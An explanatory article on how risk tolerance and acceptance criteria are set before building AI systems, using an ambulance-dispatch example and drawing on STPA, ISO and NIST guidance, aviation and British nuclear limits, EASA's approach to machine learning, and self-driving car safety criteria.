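# Defining unacceptable outcomes before building an AI system: how risk tolerance is set and who sets it

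## How unacceptable outcomes and tolerated risk are written down before design

Risk tolerance is the amount of risk that an organisation or a society is ready to bear for a given purpose. Before designing a dangerous machine, engineers try to list the outcomes it must not cause, decide what probability of each they can accept, and write a test that the finished machine has to pass. Safety engineers have worked on methods for this since the 1950s, chiefly for aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failures kill people. More recently, governments, standards bodies and companies have begun applying them to artificial intelligence (AI), from programs that analyse medical images to the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

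Teams define unacceptable outcomes before design partly because constraints are harder to build in later. Teams that discover an ethical constraint late tend to add it awkwardly or ignore it, according to SE-ML's *Specify Responsible AI Requirements Before Development Begins*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning. A team that has already paid for a system and knows its error rate also has a strong incentive to call that rate acceptable.

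Suppose an ambulance service wants software that listens to emergency calls and ranks those still waiting by urgency for dispatchers. Sooner or later it will rank a heart attack too low. Someone has to decide how often that is acceptable, preferably before the service signs a contract.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from two international standards, which define risk differently. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general guideline better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, is for people who draft product-safety standards and defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The narrower definition suits the ambulance service, which wants to know how often the software will delay help and how badly those delays will harm patients.

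Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If a nurse reviews every call that the software ranks low, the nurse and the software will still both miss some heart attacks. ISO/IEC holds that every product carries some residual risk, so it defines safety as freedom only from risk "which is not tolerable". It advises drafters to avoid the word "safe" where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

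The standards also differ on whose tolerance counts. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". Under ISO 31000 (ISO, 2018), the organisation specifies how much risk it may take, using criteria that reflect its own values, objectives and resources and take account of its obligations and stakeholders' views. An ambulance service following ISO 31000 could set the tolerance itself after a consultation, but under Guide 51 it would have to find out what residents value, and the guide offers no procedure for doing so.

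An acceptance criterion is a test, fixed in advance, that a system must pass before anyone uses it. Neither standard defines "acceptance criterion". The nearest ISO term is "risk criteria". *ISO 31000:2018*, a chapter of an open textbook from eCampusOntario, explains these as the terms of reference for judging how significant a risk is.

"Threshold" has three meanings that are easily confused. A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to no more than one avoidable death per million calls. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop, and it is used as a proxy for risk when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. The ambulance service might rule that the software needs a second, independent check once it can send crews without a dispatcher's approval. A decision threshold is a setting inside a classifier,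 in this case the score above which the software flags a call as life-threatening. Moving it changes how many patients the software misses, and so changes the risk, but a decision threshold of 0.1 does not mean a 10% risk of death. A red line is an outcome, use or capability that an organisation rules out regardless of safeguards, and it involves no number.

### From losses to testable requirements

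System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for turning a list of unacceptable outcomes into requirements that an engineer can test. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets it out in four steps. An analyst starts with an unacceptable outcome and works back to what each part of the system, human or mechanical, has to do, whereas many older techniques start with a part that breaks and trace what follows.

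The outcomes are called losses. A loss is damage to something that stakeholders value, serious enough that they find it unacceptable, and the stakeholders must name their losses before the analysis begins. In practice management, regulators or customers may do the naming, so people whom the system affects, but who neither run it nor buy it, depend on somebody remembering to count them. For the ambulance service the list might begin:

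- L-1: A patient dies or suffers lasting injury because help comes late.
- L-2: One group of residents waits longer than others with the same need.
- L-3: Outsiders obtain what callers said in confidence.

None of the losses includes a cause, such as "the speech recogniser mishears the caller", because that would narrow the search for causes before it starts.

Hazards come next. Guide 51 defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. STPA defines it more narrowly, as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant whose engineers cannot control the wind or the location of the nearest city but can control whether radioactive material escapes. Similarly, the ambulance service can control the order of the queue but not the traffic.

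- H-1: A life-threatening call waits behind a less urgent one [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: Dispatchers have no current ranking while calls are waiting [L-1].
- H-3: Call records leave the service's control [L-3].

H-1 is a hazard because it will hurt someone on a busy night, even though it may hurt nobody on a quiet one, when a crew is free for both callers. The handbook recommends at most seven to ten hazards at this level and forbids the word "unsafe" in any of them, because the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means.

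A hazard becomes a constraint when it is restated as something that must not happen. H-1 becomes SC-1: a life-threatening call must not wait behind a less urgent one. If SC-1 fails, a second constraint requires someone to notice that the call is too low in the queue and move it up before the patient comes to harm. Neither constraint specifies a remedy, such as a nurse or a second model, so the designers can still look for the best one.

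The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what and which information comes back. Here the software ranks calls, dispatchers send crews and crews treat patients. Crews report back what they found, and worried callers ring again. The third step is to ask how each action in that diagram could cause a hazard. An action can do so in four ways, and each can be turned into a requirement. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) provides sentence templates for these requirements, such as one stating that a controller "shall provide" a command within a given number of seconds of some event.

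| How the action goes wrong | Ranking software | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It does not give top priority when a caller describes a cardiac arrest | It shall give top priority when a caller describes a cardiac arrest |
| Present when it should be absent | It gives top priority to a minor injury while few crews are free | It shall not give top priority to a minor injury while fewer than TBD crews are free |
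| Too early, too late or out of order | It gives top priority more than TBD seconds after the description | It shall give top priority within TBD seconds of the description |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It drops the call from the top before a crew sets off | It shall keep the call at the top until a crew sets off |

The fourth step is to ask why any of this might happen. The software might garble an unfamiliar accent. It might also repeat human mistakes without malfunctioning. If its makers trained it on the decisions of past dispatchers who took some complaint too lightly, it will do the same. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) makes the general point that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard.

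"TBD", for "to be determined", is the handbook's own placeholder. STPA is a worst-case method that gives engineers a list of behaviours to prevent but not the amount of failure to accept, and a requirement with a blank in it is not yet an acceptance criterion. A complete criterion might read: on 10,000 recorded calls labelled by doctors, the software gives top priority within 30 seconds to at least 98% of the life-threatening ones, and to at least 97% in every language group. STPA is the reason the criterion mentions time and language groups, but the figures of 30 seconds, 98% and 97% have to come from another source.

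STPA is slow and requires expertise that few software teams have. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, tried using a language model for part of the work on an app that recommends hiking trails. They listed 20 kinds of stakeholder and 145 losses, and from these 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. The model went through all the losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. The researchers say they would not have thought of some of the hazards, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. This was a single illustration with no comparison group, and a few of the 50 are more like missing features than hazards ("lacks a centralized dashboard"), the kind of premature solution that Leveson and Thomas warn against. Still, it suggests that generating a long list now takes little time or money, though deciding which items matter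 remains difficult. The researchers took only three hazards forward to the design stage.

### Where the number comes from

ISO/IEC lists several grounds for setting a tolerable level of risk, including society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, and cost effectiveness, but doesn't rank them. In practice, people have used about half a dozen methods to set it.

One way to set a tolerable level of risk is to look at the risks people already accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society arrives at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and correction, and that analysts can find those balances in historical data. He plotted deaths per person per hour of exposure against the average annual benefit to each person involved. The best-known result, as Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance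 Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”* summarises it, is that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. People don't choose which software answers their emergency call, so by this reasoning the ambulance service should meet the stricter limit for involuntary risks. But people may have put up with a risk because they did not know about it or could not do anything about it. Starr conceded that authorities and dogma distort public acceptance.

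The obvious alternative is to ask people. "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", a 1978 paper by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues, used rating scales from experimental psychology to measure how people judge different technologies. It treated risk as having many characteristics besides the number of deaths, such as how immediately the harm strikes. This helps to explain why nuclear power feels more dangerous to many people than driving, although cars kill and injure far more of them. Whether this counts against the method is disputed. Those who think only deaths should count will see a bias that needs correcting, while those who think dread and lack of control are themselves bad will see information that a death count leaves out. Either way, the answers vary with the person and the question, and someone still has to decide how to turn them into a figure such as 98%.

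Cost-benefit analysis does yield a figure, because economists can put a price on safety by looking at what people accept in return for danger. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* describes studies of American wages in which workers facing an extra one-in-100,000 annual risk of a fatal accident earned about 61 dollars more a year. Among 100,000 such workers, one extra death would be expected each year and the extra pay would total about 6.1 million dollars, which is the value of one statistical life. If the ambulance service takes 200,000 calls a year, and a second human listener would cut the chance of an avoidable death by one in 100,000 per call, the listeners would save two lives a year, worth about 12.2 million dollars. The service should therefore hire them if they cost less than that. But the 61 dollars came from workers who took a job and were paid for its danger, and the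 same price may not hold for a caller who did neither. The method also works poorly for harms that have no price, such as L-2, and for very uncertain ones. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge it poorly suited to safety-critical settings for such reasons.

Where data are missing, organisations turn to expert judgement. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) recommends it, alongside tests and existing records, because new AI projects have little history. Project teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiply the two scores. The result looks more precise than it is. A catastrophe in the lowest likelihood band scores 5 (1 × 5), and so does a negligible nuisance that is almost certain to happen (5 × 1). The lowest band covers everything under 5%, so a one-in-25 chance of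 catastrophe gets the same score as a one-in-a-million chance. Teams may add weights, and a board can set the score aside, but its decision then rests on its members' judgement instead of the score.

British safety practice divides risks into three bands under a rule called ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". Nothing can justify risks in the top band, and risks in the bottom band are low enough to accept without further treatment. In the middle band, the operator must keep cutting risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain. This is stricter than plain cost-benefit analysis. If the second listeners cost 15 million dollars a year and brought a benefit of 12.2 million, they would fail a cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the service would probably have to hire them, since 15 is not grossly more than 12.2. However, the rule does not fix the edges of the bands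 (British nuclear regulators publish figures for theirs), and "grossly" is open to argument. The operator usually makes that argument, and also pays for the safeguards and knows most about their cost.

The last method is to require that a new system be no worse than what exists. European transport regulators call their version GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". For the ambulance service, this means measuring how often human dispatchers misjudge a call and requiring the software to do no worse. This avoids an argument about absolute numbers, but averages can hide how errors are distributed. If dispatchers miss 3% of heart attacks roughly at random, and the software also misses 3% but nearly all among people with one accent, the software passes the test while causing L-2.

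The baseline can also move. Many developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, judge marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. They warn that total risk may then climb unnoticed. For example, if each release is allowed to be 5% riskier than the one before, fourteen releases could each pass and together nearly double the risk.

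### From the costs of error to a decision threshold

With a classifier, part of the problem has an exact solution. Suppose the ranking software assigns each call a probability p of being life-threatening, and the service must choose the value of p above which a call goes to the top. A false positive sends a crew in a hurry to someone who could have waited, and carries a penalty C_FP. A false negative leaves someone in danger waiting, and carries a penalty C_FN. Correct decisions carry no penalty.

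If the software raises the alarm, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it stays silent, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Raising the alarm is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a wrong alarm, the threshold for flagging a call is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1. Among 100 calls that each have a 0.1 probability of being life-threatening, about ten will be. Flagging all 100 produces about 90 wrong alarms, or 90 units of harm if each counts as one unit. Flagging none misses about ten cases at nine units each, which is also 90. At 0.1 the two policies do equal harm, and above it flagging does less.

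A person has to choose the ratio of nine. The service can learn from recordings of past calls how often each error happens and what became of the patients, but not how many wrongly hurried ambulances are as bad as one neglected heart attack. Leaving the software on its default threshold also sets a ratio, because any threshold t implies that a missed case is (1 − t) / t times as bad as a wrong alarm. A default of 0.5 treats the two as equally bad, which hardly anyone would defend for cardiac arrests, while a threshold of 0.01 treats a missed case as 99 times as bad.

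The derivation assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that one in ten calls scored 0.1 is life-threatening, and that the costs of errors are the same for every call. In real services, those costs vary. When only one crew is free, a false alarm may lead to another patient's death, so C_FP is higher and the threshold should be higher too. Even the best threshold may give poor results if the classifier is poor. The service could correctly set the threshold at 0.1 and still find that the software misses a fifth of all heart attacks, so it also needs an acceptance criterion.

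### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. If a system poses an unacceptable risk, for instance because it is already doing serious harm or could cause a catastrophe, NIST advises the organisation to stop building and using it, "in a safe manner", until the risk is under control. An organisation that follows this advice needs a maximum tolerance, a level of risk above which it will not deploy a system.

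NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because what is acceptable depends heavily on context and changes over time. Under the framework, organisations should follow any limits that laws or their industry already impose, and "define reasonable risk tolerance" themselves where none exist. There is a fair argument for this, since no single figure could suit both a film recommender and an ambulance queue. But it means that two ambulance services could buy the same software, tolerate very different rates of missed heart attacks, and both follow the framework. NIST also admits that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled how to specify a tolerance.

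The UK government goes further than NIST on who should decide. It wants the departmental board to sign off on the appetite for AI risk. It calls defining that appetite the most challenging part of any AI risk toolkit, and provides examples for departments to replace with their own.

### Models without a fixed purpose

All of this assumed that the ambulance service knew what its software was for. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know this, because people may use the same model to rank emergency calls, draft wedding speeches and help attack a hospital's network.

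A developer can still write that the model must not cause deaths, because losses are defined without reference to a particular use. The chain from losses to requirements breaks at the next step, hazards, which are states of a system with a boundary. Ziosi and colleagues describe how hard it is to draw that boundary when other firms fine-tune a model, connect it to tools and build it into their own products, each of which can change what the model can do. The ambulance service can identify H-1 but can't retrain the model, and the developer, which can, may never hear of it. Probabilities are even harder to estimate, because they depend on who uses the model and for what, and some of the gravest harms have no record to estimate them from.

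Timing is also a difficulty. In standards, developers set objectives at the start, but they cannot fully predict a model's performance before training. Ziosi and colleagues question when a frontier developer can be confident that it knows enough to set objectives.

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose that developers work from reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses instead of a single intended purpose. They also propose that developers set risk-tolerance thresholds and check them at each go/no-go decision, including decisions to invest in a major new stage of development. This is workable to the extent that developers can foresee how a model will be used, but it leaves each developer to choose its own thresholds. Frontier companies have mostly turned to capability thresholds, which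 they can test without knowing every use. Ziosi and colleagues note that such thresholds often show that harm is possible but leave out the circumstances that make it likely.

Other researchers have applied STPA itself to frontier models. One constraint in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires that safeguards and oversight match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. The constraint is sensible, but no one can test it until someone devises a scale for comparing safeguards with capabilities.

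Since nobody can foresee everything, the usual advice is to write limits early and revise them. ISO calls for risk criteria to be set at the beginning and continually reviewed. SE-ML recommends treating the first specification as "a hypothesis to be validated, not a contract to be executed". This is surely right for the list of losses and hazards, because a team that learns of a new way to hurt people ought to add it. But revising a pass mark can let a failing system through. If the ambulance service lowers its 98% to 95% after the software scores 96%, it has revised its criteria in light of experience, but it has also removed the only thing that would have stopped the purchase. Neither ISO nor SE-ML distinguishes between tightening a limit and loosening one.

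## Aircraft and nuclear plants: numerical limits set by regulators

Public authorities have long set numerical risk limits for civil aviation and nuclear power, which STPA does not provide. Writers on AI often cite the aviation limit, which allows a failure that would probably destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

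British regulators worked out the figure while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The history is in an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for makers of large aircraft. The regulators put the existing rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They "roughly estimated" that 10% of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that such hazards should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking every possible failure against that combined total proved impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

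1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Only the accident rate was close to a measurement, and it was accurate at best to the nearest power of ten. The 10% was an estimate, and the regulators assumed a hundred failure conditions for convenience. If they had assumed a thousand, the limit would now be one in ten billion.

Aircraft had been crashing once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of those crashes. Officials turned this record into a standard by deciding that systems should cause crashes no more often than they already did. This was the most important choice in setting the limit, and it was a judgment rather than a calculation, since officials could equally have started from half the accident rate.

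*Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the helicopter trade magazine Vertical, gives a different account. According to the article, the accident rate in the 1970s was about four per million hours, with aircraft systems causing about four accidents per ten million hours. Regulators set the target at one per ten million because they wanted aviation to become safer. The target is the same in both accounts, but here it requires a fourfold improvement instead of preserving the existing level of safety.

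The UK Military Aviation Authority's *RA1230 Issue 6* tolerates the loss of one aircraft to a technical fault per million flying hours, a rate ten times the civil allowance for all systems together. The difference presumably reflects what each regulator thinks flying is worth, not their engineers' ability to calculate risk.

For less serious failures the FAA allows higher probabilities, and each step down in severity raises the allowance a hundredfold.

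| Class of failure | Effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

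The regulation itself requires a catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable" and gives no number. The FAA explains the phrase as meaning that the failure is not expected to happen in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in all. A single failure condition at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would occur 0.09 times on average in those hours, which is consistent with the FAA's explanation. A hundred such conditions would bring down about nine aircraft. The FAA insists that the numerical values are not its goals or expectations for accident rates, and it has kept them because airliners' safety in service has remained acceptable.

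In addition to the numerical limit, the FAA requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer can't rely on one very reliable component. The agency also won't accept a calculation that puts a failure's probability below one in a billion if experience shows that the failure happens.

### Why software gets no failure probability

Probabilities suit parts that wear out, because a manufacturer can run a thousand pumps, count the failures, and work out how rarely two independent pumps will fail together. Software fails from mistakes rather than wear. If a programmer has misunderstood what should happen in some rare condition, every copy of the program contains the mistake, and installing a second copy gives no protection against it.

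In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear plants, explained that engineers cannot test a program on every combination of inputs because there are too many. Having separate teams write several programs has limited benefit, because experiments had found that different designers sometimes make similar mistakes. HSE concluded that no one could justifiably claim that safety software would fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. It insisted that new British plants back up such software with a simpler, hardwired system.

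Aviation regulators instead control how developers produce the software. This method, called development assurance, uses structured reviews, analysis and testing to find errors in the requirements and the code. The required rigour depends on how much harm a failure could do. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, programs whose failure could be catastrophic are level A and get the most scrutiny, while those whose failure has no effect on safety are level E and need none. For level A software, the regulator accepts evidence that developers worked with the required rigour, and doesn't make them show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

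### Britain's nuclear limits

Britain's limits for nuclear risk grew out of public inquiries. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station, reported that the public had too little information to understand the basis of nuclear safety regulation. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish tolerable levels of risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. HSE published a document with its figures in 1988, invited comments and published those too. A second inquiry, led by Michael Barnes, examined the figures while considering a new station at Hinkley Point, and HSE revised the document in 1992.

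HSE set its upper limit for workers at a risk of death of 1 in 1,000 a year. It found that this was about the highest risk that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted, apart from fishermen and some small groups such as divers, though it admitted that the statistics it used to compare occupations had gaps. For members of the public it chose a limit of 1 in 10,000. This tenfold reduction did not rest on statistics; HSE simply wrote that "it seems clear" the public's limit should be at least ten times lower. Starr's thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks would have put the public's limit at 1 in a million.

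HSE instead set its lower limit at 1 in a million a year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE judged that a risk this small does not worry people or change how they behave. ALARP applies between the two limits.

Barnes wanted the public's limit to be 1 in 100,000. HSE refused to impose this stricter limit on every industrial plant but adopted it as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because it was "broadly achievable and measurable". HSE also rejected Barnes's proposal to make an average risk of 1 in 5,000 the standard for workers, because the average depends on which workers the operator counts.

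One inquiry asked for limits, the regulator, HSE, proposed them, and another inquiry pressed for stricter ones. HSE left the final judgement on whether nuclear power's benefits justify its risks to "Parliament and the public". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has since taken over from HSE. It traces its accident targets to arguments at public inquiries and to policy statements, and does not treat the targets as legal limits.

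HSE's limits are for one person's risk of dying in a year, though papers on AI sometimes misquote them as the chance of an accident per plant per year. To calculate the risk, analysts imagine someone living near the plant, then combine the chance of each kind of accident with the chance that it would kill that person, given the weather, the distance and the time spent indoors. Suppose a plant has an accident once a century, and each accident has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a particular neighbour. The neighbour's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is the upper limit, even though the chance of an accident is a hundred times higher.

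American regulators do measure risk per plant-year. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four other industries, says US operators must keep the risk of reactor core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Some of the confusion may arise because the figures happen to share the same digits.

An individual limit doesn't reflect how many people share the risk, so ONR has separate figures for accidents that kill 100 or more. The upper limit for such accidents is 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site, and the lower is 1 in 10 million. These figures are a better starting point than the individual limit for anyone seeking a British precedent for catastrophic AI risk.

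ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of its guidance to inspectors, keeps both limits, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The draft proposes to rename ONR's numerical targets "risk indicators" and to replace "basic safety objective", the name for the lower limit, with "regulatory focus level". Inspectors should not ask for improvements once risk is below that level, and ONR does not want operators to treat it as a goal. The revision followed pressure to make regulation cheaper and faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review for the British government, had reported complaints that the system was slow, inefficient and costly. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for publishing the final text.

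Under the draft, an older plant that exceeds the upper limit may keep operating if its operator shows that nothing reasonably practicable would cut the risk in the short term and has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible. Otherwise inspectors consider shutting it down. The limits have "no legal status". ONR's power comes from the licence that anyone needs to install or operate a nuclear plant.

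### How EASA is fitting machine learning into the scheme

Development assurance does not suit machine learning. With conventional software, engineers write down what a program must do and check that the code does it. They can't do this line by line for a neural network that learns to recognise runways from photographs, because its behaviour comes from the photographs and the training.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed "learning assurance" to fill the gap. According to Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021), this means checking whether the data are correct, complete and representative, and verifying the learning process as well as the finished model. EASA said the main difficulty is guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on data it has never seen.

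In November 2025, prompted by the EU AI Act, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would write this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and on advanced automation that may operate with no human present. Much of the framework is still in draft, but EASA has already applied earlier versions of the guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

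EASA is changing the evidence it asks for but not the level of safety it expects. "Introduction of AI technology cannot lower safety expectations," EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. Applicants have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that it performs reliably within them, and link that evidence to the usual safety assessment. After approval, someone has to watch for declining performance and changes in the incoming data.

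A typical learned model fails far more often than the catastrophic limit allows. For example, a manufacturer could not let a runway detector that missed one runway in 10,000 land an aircraft unaided. It could use the detector where a miss would be minor, or alongside an independent instrument, so that both would have to fail at once to cause a catastrophe. Consistent with this, Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be in systems that alert pilots to a possible runway overrun. Even then, the pilot is an uncertain safeguard. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and the FAA does not think it feasible to quantify flight crews' errors.

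### Can frontier AI borrow these limits?

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought nuclear and aviation representatives together with AI companies to discuss thresholds. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, their account of the meeting, participants thought similar probability thresholds would be hard to set for frontier AI because the systems are new and constantly changing, data on past incidents is limited, and people can use the systems for almost anything.

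A shortage of accidents does not by itself rule out numerical limits. Aviation had an accident rate to work from, but major nuclear releases are too rare to provide one. Nuclear engineers instead combined the failure rates of components along every sequence of faults they could identify. They then allowed for human error, which HSE thought would raise the probability of a large release by less than a factor of ten. This worked because they could analyse a plant as a set of separate components. Nobody has yet divided a large neural network into parts with known and independent failure rates, so the same method can't yet be used for one.

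General-purpose models also have no bounded use, which is harder to get around. Aircraft makers know roughly what conditions their aircraft will meet, and the FAA publishes probabilities they may use, such as a headwind above 25 knots at take-off or landing on one flight in 100 and a lavatory fire on one flight in four million. No one can make such a table for the requests that people will send to a general-purpose model. Some of those people will also be trying to do harm, and unlike gusts, which arrive at random, they will keep trying until something works. Aviation's practice of multiplying the probabilities of independent failures doesn't work when someone is deliberately making the failures coincide.

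AI systems have no obvious equivalent of a flight hour either. If a model answered a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion requests would permit one catastrophe a day.

Frontier AI has also lacked a regulator with the power to refuse approval. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, aviation, food and pharmaceutical industries, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and companies must prove that they meet it. In AI, they found that companies mainly govern themselves and that government oversight relies mostly on voluntary commitments. This is a reason to create a regulator, but it has little bearing on whether a numerical limit would make sense once a regulator existed.

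Some participants at the summit answered that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Waiting for good accident data before setting limits can also mean that the limits come only after serious accidents. Behrens and Özcan add that several industries introduced limits only after a disaster. The United States, for example, adopted safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures that decade.

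A limit does not have to be precise to be useful. Aviation's figure rests on a rough tenth and an assumed hundred, and regulators have used it for decades, though always alongside the rule against single failures and an agency that can withhold approval. A rough limit can settle a case when the estimate is far enough from it. For example, ONR's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If a developer estimated its model's risk of such an accident at 1 in 1,000 a year, and could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the model would exceed the limit even at the low end of 1 in 10,000.

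A numerical limit is hard to apply when an honest risk estimate ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 million, as it easily could for a frontier model. The limit then falls inside the range, and the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. In aviation, the applicant has it. When a manufacturer cannot validate a critical assumption, the FAA expects it to build in extra conservatism. Under the same rule, an AI developer would have to narrow its range or add safeguards before releasing the model. Supporters of numerical limits would say this is the discipline they want. Developers could fairly object that very few new models would pass, and a government would have to decide whether the rule should be that restrictive.

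## Self-driving cars: how safe is safe enough

Regulators of self-driving cars, unlike regulators of frontier AI, have a long record of the accidents they want to prevent. In 2013, for example, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles travelled. A human driver is a natural benchmark for a driverless car, and British, German, EU and UN rule-makers have all used one. They differ over what kind of human driver to use and how a developer should prove that its car meets the standard.

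### Four criteria

The lowest safety standard for a self-driving car is the average human driver. Germany's transport minister asked an ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, to consider the question. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) advised the state to license automated driving only if it could be expected to cause less harm than human driving. The report called this a "positive balance of risks", which engineers now call a positive risk balance. It is slightly stricter than GAMAB, the rule that a new system be no worse than what exists, because the car has to be an improvement. But the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and who cause more than their share of deaths, so a car could be safer than average and still be worse than most sober drivers.

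Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to ensure that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that British roads will be safer with them than without them. Crash statistics don't sort drivers by carefulness, so in its draft principles, published for consultation in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the transport department describes such drivers mainly by what they do. They control the vehicle, anticipate hazards, obey traffic rules, deal safely with other road users and adapt to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for lane-keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

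The UK government reasons that if self-driving vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. This reasoning is plausible for people, since anyone who can handle a busy roundabout can usually also recognise an overturned lorry. A machine may have only one of those skills, and a test of ordinary driving would not reveal the missing one.

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the official clearance of a vehicle design, for fully automated vehicles. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, which officials drew from accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition is a hundred times lower. The EU limit is optional, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its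 vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

Developers also commonly adopt "absence of unreasonable risk" as their own criterion. They argue that a system meets it in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the residual risk is acceptable. The phrase means little until someone defines "unreasonable". The European Commission considers a risk unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

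The same car can pass one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose a robotaxi averages 25 miles per hour and has 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, while careful and competent drivers would have 0.5 if anyone could count their crashes separately.

| Criterion | Limit, in deaths per 100 million miles | Robotaxi with 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | 1.09 | Passes |
| As safe as a careful and competent driver | 0.5 (assumed) | Fails |
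| One death per ten million hours | 0.4 at 25 miles per hour | Fails |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Depends on the developer's definition | Could do either |

If traffic jams slowed the robotaxi to 12 miles per hour and it still had 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles, it would pass the hourly test. It would take more hours to cover the same distance, which would raise the limit to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles.

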